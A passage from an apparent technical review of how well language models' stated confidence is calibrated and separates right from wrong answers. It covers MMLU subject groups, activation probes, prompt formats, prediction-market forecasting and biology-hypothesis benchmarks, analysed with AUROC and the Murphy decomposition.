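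The cause of the overconfidence matters to an evaluator who wants to predict calibration in an untested subject, but not to a lawyer who relies on a stated 90%, since the unexpected errors are the same either way. The evaluator could estimate the overconfidence of a model like Llama-3-70B from a rough idea of its accuracy in the new subject. A model like DeepSeek-R1 can be overconfident in one subject and underconfident in another at the same accuracy, so the evaluator has to collect its answers in the new subject and measure its calibration directly.

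## Where confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones

An evaluator who has measured a model's calibration in law can estimate how many of its answers marked 90% are wrong. Identifying which ones requires discrimination, which rescaling the confidence scores can't provide. Discrimination varies by subject, and it may be low because the model has no usable information about its own mistakes, because the question format interferes, or because the model has this information but doesn't reflect it in its stated confidence.

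### Discrimination in six groups of subjects

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compares 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. Cacioli sorted 56 of the subjects into six groups and drew 250 questions from each. In March and April 2026, Cacioli prompted the models for the letter of the answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100, without instructing them to reason first.

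The first version of the study contained a serious error. When the program that read the models' replies found no confidence, it filled in 50. It did this for 980 of the 1,500 replies from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which then seemed to have almost no discrimination (an AUROC of 0.530). On its 518 usable replies the AUROC is 0.800. The second version removes the invented values and withdraws the claims that rested on them. Its averages are:

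| Group of subjects | Mean AUROC | Models for which it ranks first | Models for which it ranks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Only the top and bottom of this ranking are well supported. When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, the applied group ranked first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each ranked in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. The applied group also stays first when precise estimates get more weight. After correction for multiple comparisons, it is significantly ahead of every group except factual recall, and no other difference between groups is significant.

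Individual models follow the order loosely. The applied group is in the top two for 21 of the 33 models, whereas we would expect 11 if the ranks were random. At least one of formal reasoning and natural science is in the bottom two for 27 models, but we would expect about 20 by chance.

Difficulty doesn't explain the order in any simple way. The applied group had the lowest mean accuracy (82.8%) and the humanities the highest (92.2%). Within models, the correlation between a group's accuracy and its AUROC was 0.01. Cacioli suggests that applied questions, such as those on medicine or accounting, depend on specific knowledge that a model either has or lacks, while a chain of plausible steps in formal reasoning can end in a wrong answer. The study didn't test this explanation.

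The grouping of subjects is also questionable. Models' AUROCs in two subjects were no more closely related when the subjects came from the same group. When Cacioli ranked 47 subjects individually, the applied subjects had an average rank of 19.6, with the science subjects close behind at 21.1 and the formal subjects at 28.8. The applied subjects were not significantly ahead of the other two groups combined.

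Pooling may explain part of the difference between the two results, because a group's AUROC also rises if a model is just less confident on the group's harder subjects.

### How far to trust one model's profile

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the widest spread between groups of any model in the study. Its AUROC is 0.712 overall, 0.889 in the applied group and 0.485 in natural science, which is slightly worse than chance. An evaluator who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to suspect a problem in natural science.

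However, the run stopped early, and the science result rests on seven wrong answers out of 171. Its 95% interval is narrow, from 0.470 to 0.497. The figures are what we would expect if all seven wrong answers, and all but five of the 164 right ones, had the same top confidence. Ties count half, so AUROC would be 0.5 × 159/164 = 0.485. The bootstrap resamples the same seven tied errors, so it can't measure how much seven other errors might have changed the result.

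Suppose that 35% of the model's science errors have lower confidence. A sample of seven would still include none of them about 5% of the time, and the true AUROC would be about 0.66, well above chance but well below 0.794, the bottom of the interval for the applied group. The gap between the two groups is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain and Cacioli picked out this model because its spread was the largest. With so few errors, one or two mistakes in the test's answer key could also change the result a lot.

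The evidence from GPT-5.4 is firmer because it made more mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.818 (interval 0.735 to 0.887) in the applied group, with 29 errors, and 0.539 (interval 0.452 to 0.631) in formal reasoning, with 41 errors. The intervals do not overlap. In formal reasoning, the model's confidence was almost no help in identifying its errors.

Most profiles are much less certain. Cacioli randomly split the questions in half and computed each model's six AUROCs on both halves. The median correlation between the halves was only 0.16, so a model's strong and weak groups on one half poorly predict those on the other. Overall AUROC was far more repeatable, with a correlation of 0.87 across models.

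A rerun of Zhipu's GLM-5 three months after the first run shows the same instability. The model answered the same 598 questions, and 98.5% of its answers were marked the same, but its AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.709 in natural science and from 0.609 to 0.757 in formal reasoning. Each of these figures is based on three to five errors, so Cacioli advises against using the published profiles to decide where to trust a particular model.

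### Fewer errors or better doubt

A newer model can have a higher AUROC than its predecessor without being better at assigning lower confidence to its wrong answers. Suppose an older model answers 100 questions. It gets 80 right, each with 95% confidence, and 20 wrong, ten with 95% confidence and ten with 60%. Its AUROC is 0.75, because half the wrong answers tie with the right ones and the other half rank below them.

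One successor learns the answers to the ten questions that the older model got wrong at 95%, and nothing else changes. Another gets the same 20 questions wrong but lowers its confidence to 60% on all of them. Both reach an AUROC of 1:

| | Accuracy | AUROC | MCB | DSC | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 0.75 | 0.039 | 0.071 | 0.160 | 0.128 |
| Successor with fewer errors | 90% | 1 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
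| Successor with better doubt | 80% | 1 | 0.074 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.074 |

The decomposition distinguishes the two successors. In the first, UNC falls because more answers are right, and DSC rises only a little. In the second, UNC stays the same and DSC more than doubles. Its MCB also rises, because it now gives 60% confidence to 20 answers that are all wrong.

With real models, fewer errors and lower confidence in the remaining errors usually occur together, so Cacioli compared pairs of models on the questions that the earlier model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, both open models from Google. The newer model answered 83% of these questions correctly. On those it still got wrong, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower, which could be due to chance. It also made 32 new errors, with a mean confidence of 91%.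 Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer errors.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.798, up from 0.708 for Opus 4.1, but it corrected only 35% of the earlier model's confident errors. On the errors it didn't correct, mean confidence fell from 89% for Opus 4.1 to 81% for Opus 4.5. Some drop is expected because the questions were chosen for the earlier model's high confidence, but this effect is probably small, since the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 showed no drop.

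Gemma 4 also shows that AUROC ignores how high the confidence is. A model can rank its answers fairly well while placing nearly all of them above 90%, and a user who reads "91%" beside a wrong answer has little reason to check it. Cacioli reports no calibration terms, so the study can't show whether models are overconfident in the applied subjects where they discriminate best. Unlike DSC, AUROC doesn't measure how much the confidence adds to knowing the accuracy. Cacioli has published every answer and confidence, so others could compute the missing terms.

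### Different tests, different orders

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 80 models on the harder MMLU-Pro and found nearly the opposite order. Average AUROC was more than 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, philosophy, history and psychology, and the pattern held for all three of the study's methods for estimating uncertainty. The study also found that models' ranks on calibration were almost unrelated to their ranks on discrimination, a result Xi and colleagues cite.

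The results conflict partly because the studies label subjects differently. Law belongs to Cacioli's best group and to the worse group here, while the MMLU-Pro study counts health and biology as reasoning subjects. But labels can't explain why mathematics and physics also change places.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks ranging from chess puzzles to reading comprehension. They used other language models to classify the tasks by the kind of thinking required. Failures were again easier to predict on tasks that need recall or recognition than on those that need several steps of reasoning, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

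*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were well calibrated when retrieving knowledge but poorly calibrated on graduate-level research questions. It also notes that high accuracy often hides overconfidence.

It is hard to conclude from these results that models discriminate well or badly in a subject in general, because the ranking of subjects depends on the test, and possibly on whether the model works through the problem before it gives a confidence.

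### Three readings of the same answers

If one measure of confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, another may succeed. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg tested this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and tests in advance, and used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics problems.

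For stated confidence, the model chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers converted each label to a fixed number. They also measured agreement among ten sampled answers, and trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether those answers would disagree. They then calibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and question set. All three signals were available for 842 test questions from ten combinations, and 28% of the answers were right:

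| Signal | ECE | MCB | DSC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence is the best signal by ECE and agreement is the worst, but the Brier score reverses the order. Agreement's MCB is about 0.006 higher than that of stated confidence, but its DSC is 0.032 higher, which outweighs the worse calibration. Stated confidence has a low ECE because it stays close to the overall accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations, it never exceeds 50% after calibration.

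The table probably understates the advantage of agreement, because it pools ten combinations of different difficulty. The researchers calibrated the signals within each combination, so H should be near zero, and the pooled DSC is then roughly the average within-combination DSC plus V, the spread of accuracy between combinations. V is the same for all three signals and can't be much above 0.032, the pooled DSC of stated confidence. Within combinations, agreement therefore has a DSC of about 0.032 or more, while stated confidence has one between zero and about 0.032. Agreement's DSC is at least twice as large and may be many times larger.

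Larger models can give the opposite result. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared similar signals on 99 trivia questions. A DeepSeek model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.765 for agreement between its answer and repeated samples. For a Claude Sonnet model, the figures were 0.937 and 0.790. Stated confidence also had the better Brier score for both models. The sample is tiny, and the DeepSeek model got only about nine questions wrong. The result is still plausible because repeated sampling can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time.

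P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, was underconfident for DeepSeek, averaging 78% against an accuracy of 91%, but for Sonnet it had the highest AUROC of any signal, 0.959. A method that works for one model may therefore need retesting on another.

### Information that doesn't reach the stated number

Xi and colleagues examined whether a model contains information about its mistakes that its stated confidence lacks. In their tests of Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B on four factual datasets, a linear probe read the activations just before the final answer. They trained it on a separate set of TriviaQA questions and then applied it to all four datasets. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

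| Dataset | Accuracy | Stated MCB | Probe MCB | Stated DSC | Probe DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.052 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.116 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.297 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.098 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.207 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.480 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

On the first three datasets, the probe has two to three times the DSC of stated confidence. The model's activations therefore contain information about which answers are wrong, and much of it is missing from the stated confidence. The probe could score some answers for which the model gave no usable confidence, but its advantage remained when the researchers compared the methods on the same questions.

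On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions, the stated confidence is badly miscalibrated and neither signal has much DSC. The probe's DSC is 0.004, about 7% of UNC, compared with 59% on TriviaQA. Its AUROC on SimpleQA is 0.704, but there are so few right answers that even a high-confidence group consists mostly of errors. The model may have little information about which of its answers are right, or a probe trained on ordinary trivia may miss information that a probe trained on SimpleQA would find.

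The probe is also much better at identifying which questions a model tends to answer correctly than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For questions where a model gave both right and wrong answers in ten attempts, Xi and colleagues computed AUROC among the answers to the same question. It was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, compared with overall values above 0.9 on TriviaQA.

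The probe is of limited use for choosing between answers to the same question. With 32 answers to each TriviaQA question, taking the one with the highest probe score gave Qwen an accuracy of 77.8%, almost the same as taking the most common answer (77.1%). At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of questions. The probe could still help a user decide which questions to look up.

### Ratings of effort and ability

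Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models to rate confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and how far the task served the model's goals, each from 1 to 10. They treated these ratings as possible predictors of errors, without assuming that a model experiences effort or anything else.

They reversed the effort scale, so that low effort counts as a prediction of success, and used the Murphy decomposition. Averaging their results for the harder tasks over all 12 models gives a discrimination score (DSC) of 0.046 for effort and 0.020 for confidence. The difference was especially large for Gemini 3 Flash (0.052 against 0.012) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.050 against 0.011). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, since its rating of ability had a higher DSC (0.071) than either effort or confidence.

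Effort also had a much lower average MCB on these tasks (0.042, compared with 0.202 for confidence), but DSC is a fairer basis for comparison. The ratings aren't probabilities, so the researchers rescaled them, setting the lowest rating on each scale to 0 and the highest to 1. A different conversion would have changed MCB but not DSC.

Some of the advantage of effort ratings over confidence probably comes from pooling tasks, since effort ratings may partly reflect which tasks are harder. The results are less one-sided when the eight domains are separated. Effort won most often across domains and models, but confidence won most often in three domains on the standard tasks and in three others on the hard tasks.

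The best rating also depended on the kind of task. Effort was usually the best predictor of failure on tasks that need complex reasoning, while confidence and ability were more often the best on recall. This makes sense, because retrieving a wrong fact can take a model as little effort as retrieving a right one. The pattern was clearer across types of thinking than across subjects, so categories like "mathematics" or "science" may be too coarse for choosing a rating.

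### Before and after solving

The confidence measures so far mostly come with or after an answer, but a system may need one earlier, for example to decide whether to search for information. In *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (2026), Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, let them solve it, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The test used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles:

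| Model and domain | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude, trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude, mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Claude, logic | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

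In mathematics, Claude's confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones before Claude solved the problems, but it did so well afterwards. In logic, Claude's calibration became clearly worse and its AUROC fell, although the intervals for the two AUROCs overlap. GPT-5.4's calibration in logic improved greatly, but its AUROC barely changed, so its confidence was little better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

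Kale capped output at 450 tokens, roughly a page of text, which may have cut off some solutions in mathematics and logic. A model asked for its confidence before answering couldn't take this into account, but one shown its unfinished answer could lower its confidence for that reason. Some of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from detecting incomplete answers.

Kale also had native speakers write 201 questions in Marathi about local events. Translating the English tests into Marathi had changed calibration only modestly, but the models' confidence was much less reliable on the local questions. GPT-5.4's confidence before answering had an ECE of 0.421, more than twice its value on English trivia. Its AUROC fell only from 0.567 to 0.521 because it had already discriminated poorly on the English questions, so most of its measurable deterioration was in calibration. Claude lost more discrimination,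 with its AUROC falling from 0.656 to 0.558.

Annotators classified 200 wrong answers by cause. Those with invented facts had the highest confidence, averaging 84% before solving and still 76% afterwards, while those caused by faulty reasoning had the lowest. A model reviewing its answer may therefore be more likely to detect a doubtful argument than an invented name or date.

### Changing the prompt

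Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, tested 17 prompts on 11 models and ten datasets, and found that the reliability of stated confidence depended strongly on the prompt. Kim and Kang point out that studies that change the prompt usually change the answer too, and a new answer may deserve a different confidence. A shift in confidence therefore doesn't always mean that the model has changed its assessment of the same answer.

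Ghosh, Kumar and Garg found very low agreement between three formats for measuring a model's confidence. In the first, the model gave a number from 0 to 100, and in the second, it chose one of five labels. In the third, it could answer or pass, gaining one point for a right answer, losing two for a wrong one and scoring zero for a pass. The rank correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and decisions, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions. The researchers had required at least 0.60 for each pair.

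The models' decisions to answer or pass often contradicted their stated confidence. If p is the chance of being right, answering has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is positive whenever p is above two thirds. A model with 90% confidence should therefore always answer. Yet when these models stated 90% confidence or more, they passed 27% of the time. They stated 90% or more on 87% of all questions, so there was also little variation in confidence to correlate with anything else.

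More capable models' confidence changes less when researchers only reword the request. *Look It Up* (2025) tested two wordings on 100 questions, and the correlations between the resulting confidences were 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. Bhattacharyya and colleagues replaced their 1-to-10 scale with ten phrases, from "not at all" to "completely". Agreement between the two ratings (maximum 1) was 0.95 for GPT-5.2 mini and 0.94 for Claude, but 0.78 for Llama. In *I-CALM*, the overall accuracy of GPT-4o mini's confidence on a set of factual questions also changed little when the numerical scale changed.

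A model's stated confidence depends more on the wording of the confidence request than on the wording of the original question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied each separately and scored how stable the stated confidence was. The score was 0.986 when only the answer prompt changed and 0.913 when the confidence prompt changed. An evaluator who tries several wordings of the question but only one confidence prompt will miss the larger source of variation.

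Asking for a decision instead of a number may change how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even for large models. Cacioli had tested 20 of the 33 models on another set of 524 questions, asking them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The models' AUROC on that test had a rank correlation of 0.00 with their AUROC on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on that test but had an AUROC of 0.769 with numerical confidence on MMLU. Three Gemma 3 models made usable decisions, but their numerical confidence on MMLU barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The two tests used different questions as well as different formats, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

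### Attributing a failure to the model, format or readout

Finding the cause of poor discrimination requires changing one element while keeping the rest fixed. Xi and colleagues do this for the readout by comparing a probe with the model's stated confidence on the same answers. On three of their four datasets, they traced much of the failure to the stated confidence. No comparable experiment shows why models discriminate poorly in Cacioli's formal reasoning group.

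The prompt format is a plausible cause of the weak discrimination in formal reasoning. Cacioli's prompt told models to give the answer first, so a model without a separate reasoning stage could not work through the problem beforehand. In Kale's study, where models wrote out their reasoning, both discriminated better in mathematics than on trivia once they had solved the problems. The MMLU-Pro results are also better for mathematics. But DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, and in Cacioli's study its AUROC was still lower in formal reasoning (0.745) than in the applied group (0.843), although with 13 formal errors that comparison is only suggestive. Running the same questions with and without written reasoning would test the explanation directly.

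AUROC on TriviaQA varies widely between studies. GPT-5.4's confidence after answering had an AUROC of 0.606 in Kale's test, while the much smaller Qwen3-14B reached 0.825 in Xi and colleagues' test and the DeepSeek model in the 99-question study reached 0.956. Differences in grading may explain some of the gap. Kale used the benchmark's matching procedure, and any correct answers it rejected would probably lower AUROC. Xi and colleagues used a language model as grader and checked a sample by hand. The studies also used different question samples and confidence prompts, so GPT-5.4's low score isn't good evidence that it can't recognize its errors on trivia.

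The size and age of the models also limit the conclusions. The very low agreement between formats comes from 2024 Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the probe results come from models with 8 and 14 billion. Cacioli's study covers larger and newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.7, but developers have released stronger ones since it ran in spring 2026. These stronger models will probably make even fewer errors on MMLU, so measuring their discrimination by subject will require harder questions or a much larger number of questions.

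## Forecasts of events and of experimental results

Language models also give probabilities for events and experimental results, such as the chance that a candidate wins an election or that an experiment supports a hypothesis. The decomposition works as before, with an outcome of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The base rate is now the fraction of events that happen, so it no longer depends on the model. All models that forecast the same questions therefore have the same UNC, and any difference between their Brier scores comes from MCB and DSC.

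The term "underconfident" can be misleading for forecasts of events. A model that gives 10% to events that happen half the time counts as underconfident because its mean probability is below the observed frequency, yet it is far too sure that the events won't happen. It is clearer to say that its probabilities are too low.

### Questions from a prediction market

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and researchers often treat the price as the market's probability. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, took 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions in nine categories from one such market, Polymarket. They showed six models only the question, without search results or prices, and asked for a probability. Half of the questions resolved by the end of 2024 and half after late June 2025. The results for the later half were:

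| Model | Brier score | Constant forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −8% |

The constant forecast gives every question the same probability, the frequency of "yes" in the sample, which no forecaster could have known exactly in advance. All four Claude models beat it, but not by much. The newer Claude models did no better than the older ones, and Opus 4.6 was significantly worse than Opus 4.1.

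Li, Li and Cong treat the later questions as unseen by the models, but at least 480 of Sonnet 4.6's 1,152 later questions had resolved by January 2026, when its training data ends. That data could have included some of the outcomes, yet Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than Sonnet 4.5.

The study's appendix has the Murphy terms for only one Opus model, with all the categories pooled. It doesn't specify the version, but the scores fit Opus 4.6 better than Opus 4.1:

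| | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| MCB | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| DSC | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| UNC | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The Brier score is better on the later questions because MCB and UNC are both lower. The fall in UNC alone (0.018) is larger than the whole improvement (0.014). DSC is also lower on the later questions, which worsens the score, as would be expected if the model remembers how some of the earlier questions turned out. The model's advantage over a constant forecast, DSC minus MCB, is slightly smaller on the later questions (0.022 against 0.025). The intervals for both MCB and DSC overlap between the two periods, so chance may explain part of the change.

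### Thirty-four questions on geopolitics

Li, Li and Cong conclude that the category of a question matters far more than which Claude model answers it. Opus 4.1, for example, had a Brier score of 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. But they don't publish base rates by category, and UNC differs between domains regardless of the model. If 12% of the geopolitical events happened, UNC was about 0.10 and a constant forecast would have scored about as well as Opus 4.1. If half of them happened, UNC was 0.25 and Opus 4.1 did extremely well. Qwen2.5 7B did worse than a constant forecast overall but had its best score on geopolitics (0.149), which hints that UNC was low there.

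Comparing models within a category is safer, because they share the same UNC. On the same 34 geopolitics questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. The difference of 0.127 must come from MCB and DSC, but the two scores don't show how much comes from each. Both of these hypothetical cases fit them:

| Events that happened | UNC | Opus 4.1 MCB | Opus 4.1 DSC | Opus 4.6 MCB | Opus 4.6 DSC |
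|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 34 | 0.104 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 17 of 34 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.148 | 0 | 0.021 |

In the first case, neither model can tell the events apart, and Opus 4.6 does worse only because it assigns every event a probability of about 47%. In the second, both models are perfectly calibrated, so Opus 4.6 does worse only because it discriminates poorly. Attributing the difference to calibration therefore requires the base rate and the individual forecasts.

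The sample is also very small, at 34 questions. Five questions on which Opus 4.1 was confidently right and Opus 4.6 confidently wrong would be enough to produce the whole difference. The 34 questions are about 2% of the later sample but account for about a third of the overall gap between the two Opus models.

### What it takes to beat a market

Market prices are usually a harder standard than a constant forecast. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, define a model's edge as the market's Brier score minus the model's. Both forecast the same questions, so UNC cancels:

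edge = (model DSC − market DSC) − (model MCB − market MCB).

If the market is well calibrated, its MCB is close to zero, so the model scores better than the market only if its DSC exceeds the market's by more than the model's own MCB. For example, a model with a DSC 0.01 higher than the market's loses that advantage if its probabilities are always off by 10 percentage points, because its MCB is then also 0.01.

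Nechepurenko and Shuvalov illustrate this with simulated forecasters. The simulated market has a miscalibration (MCB) of 0.0079 and a discrimination (DSC) of 0.0581. One forecaster beats the market because its DSC is 0.0072 higher, which outweighs its 0.0028 higher MCB. Another has almost the same DSC as the market and beats it mostly by being better calibrated. The forecasters have the names of commercial models, but only as placeholders, and the numbers don't describe those models.

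Edges this small are hard to detect. Suppose the market's probability is b, the model's is p, and the outcome is x. The difference between their squared errors is

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p).

Only x is random, so if the true chance is q, the variance is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². From this, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02 requires about 350 questions, and an edge of 0.01 requires about 1,400. They assume that the events are independent, that each has a 50% chance of happening, and that the model and the market typically differ by 15 percentage points.

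The formula works for any two forecasters. If the two Opus models typically differed by 30 points on the geopolitics questions, the standard error of their 0.127 gap would be at most about 0.05, and the gap would be about two and a half standard errors. That would be fairly strong evidence if the category had been chosen in advance, but geopolitics has the largest gap between these models of the nine categories.

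In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) compared real models with market prices on 144 questions. They stored search results while the questions were still open, so every model could later read the same evidence. All the models had worse Brier scores than the market.

Much of the gap may come from missing evidence. Where the gap was large, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of it to public information the models missed as to information they misread. Switching to another search provider changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between models. Tao and colleagues also excluded questions with market prices below 10% or above 90%, which removed many easy questions. Both the models and the market would probably have better Brier scores on an unfiltered set.

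### Prophet Arena and the share of sports

On another set of questions, the best models roughly matched the market. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives models news and current prices from the prediction market Kalshi. Over 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187. GPT-5 also had a lower ECE (0.042 against 0.069), so a market's prices are not always better calibrated than a model's forecasts.

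GPT-5's slightly better Brier score than the market's could come entirely from calibration. If its calibration error were 4.2 percentage points at every probability and the market's were 6.9, their miscalibration terms (MCB) would differ by 0.003, which is the full difference in Brier score. The models also saw the market's prices and could start from its probability and adjust it, so the result doesn't show that they could match the market without seeing its prices.

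Sports made up 76% of the events. Yang, Mahns and colleagues compare categories by average Brier score, which leaves the same ambiguity as the Polymarket results. They also recomputed the scores on smaller sets with fewer sports events:

| Share of sports | Events | GPT-5 | Market | GPT-5's edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 816 | 0.179 | 0.188 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 250 | 0.146 | 0.164 | 0.018 |
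| 25% | 152 | 0.128 | 0.149 | 0.021 |

GPT-5's score improves by 0.051 as the share of sports events falls, and the market's improves by 0.039. Most of GPT-5's improvement therefore probably comes from easier questions, with lower UNC, more predictable events or both. Its edge over the market also grows, which suggests that it does relatively better outside sports. But the last set has only 152 events, and the 95% intervals for the two scores are about ±0.015 and ±0.013.

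### Biology experiments with a fixed base rate

Comparing domains is easier if they all have the same base rate. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a benchmark this way, called EDB-Bio. Each question states a hypothesis in one of three areas of biology:

- whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells (data from Tahoe-100M)
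- whether a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow (DepMap)
- whether a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction (the GWAS Catalog).

The model reads between 2 and 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and gives the probability that an experiment it hasn't seen supports the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses in each domain are supported, so UNC is 0.25 in all three and any difference in Brier score reflects calibration or discrimination. Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 2,000 questions per domain:

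| Model and domain | Brier score | AUROC | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, drug effects | 0.339 | 0.699 | 0.120 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, gene dependency | 0.268 | 0.805 | 0.088 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, genetic variants | 0.257 | 0.706 | 0.041 | 0.032 |
| Claude Opus 5, drug effects | 0.338 | 0.686 | 0.114 | 0.025 |
| Claude Opus 5, gene dependency | 0.292 | 0.805 | 0.113 | 0.068 |
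| Claude Opus 5, genetic variants | 0.202 | 0.765 | 0.008 | 0.057 |

Both models can rank the hypotheses, with an average AUROC of 0.737 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.752 for Claude Opus 5. But their average Brier scores, 0.288 and 0.277, are worse than the 0.250 they would get by always stating 50%. Only Claude on genetic variants beats that baseline. In the other five combinations of model and subject, the models lose more to miscalibration than they gain from discrimination. This is true even for gene dependency, where both models discriminate best.

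Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident, meaning their probabilities of support are too low. On drug effects, the average gap was about 33 points for both models.

One likely cause is the benchmark's artificial base rate. Only about 9% of the measurements in Tahoe-100M show a significant effect, and 9.7% of the gene and cell-line pairs in DepMap are dependencies. If a model uses a base rate near 10%, it will forecast about 10% when the evidence is neutral, but the right answer in a balanced set is 50%. Claude was well calibrated and GPT-5.6 Sol had its lowest MCB on the GWAS Catalog, which consists mostly of positive findings.

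The base rate probably isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers told models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and discrimination got worse. Still, some of the miscalibration in the table could disappear or reverse on hypotheses sampled at their natural rate.

### Training on proper scores

Igoe and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 32,000 questions from each domain. The version with the best Brier score outputs a single probability instead of text, and they trained it to minimize the log score. Its average Brier score was 0.177, compared with 0.334 for the original model answering without written reasoning. About two thirds of the improvement came from MCB, which fell from 0.110 to 0.008. The rest came from DSC, which rose from 0.025 to 0.079, above Claude Opus 5's 0.050. The trained classifier still led in Brier score after the researchers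 recalibrated every model on labelled examples.

Two other versions state their probability in text and were trained with a reward of 1 minus the Brier penalty. They were even better calibrated, with an MCB of about 0.002, but their DSC was lower, at 0.058 for the version that answers immediately and 0.045 for the one that reasons first. Both scores are proper, so the choice of score may not explain the difference. The classifier can output any probability, while the other two produce fewer than 100 distinct values.

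A model could be well calibrated overall and still respond incorrectly to individual results. The researchers revealed the evidence one result at a time and compared each change in the log-odds with the change that the outcomes justified. The classifier's changes were more than twice the justified size, while those of the text version that answers immediately were close to it.

Some test hypotheses also appeared as evidence in the training data, including 53% of those on genetic variants. Removing them changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005 and didn't change any rankings, so this overlap doesn't explain the gains.

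### Applying the training to a new domain

To find out whether the gains carry over, Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third. The table compares the original model, this classifier, and the one trained on all three domains:

| Test domain | Measure | Original model | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | Brier score | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
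| | MCB | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| | DSC | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| Gene dependency | Brier score | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| | MCB | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
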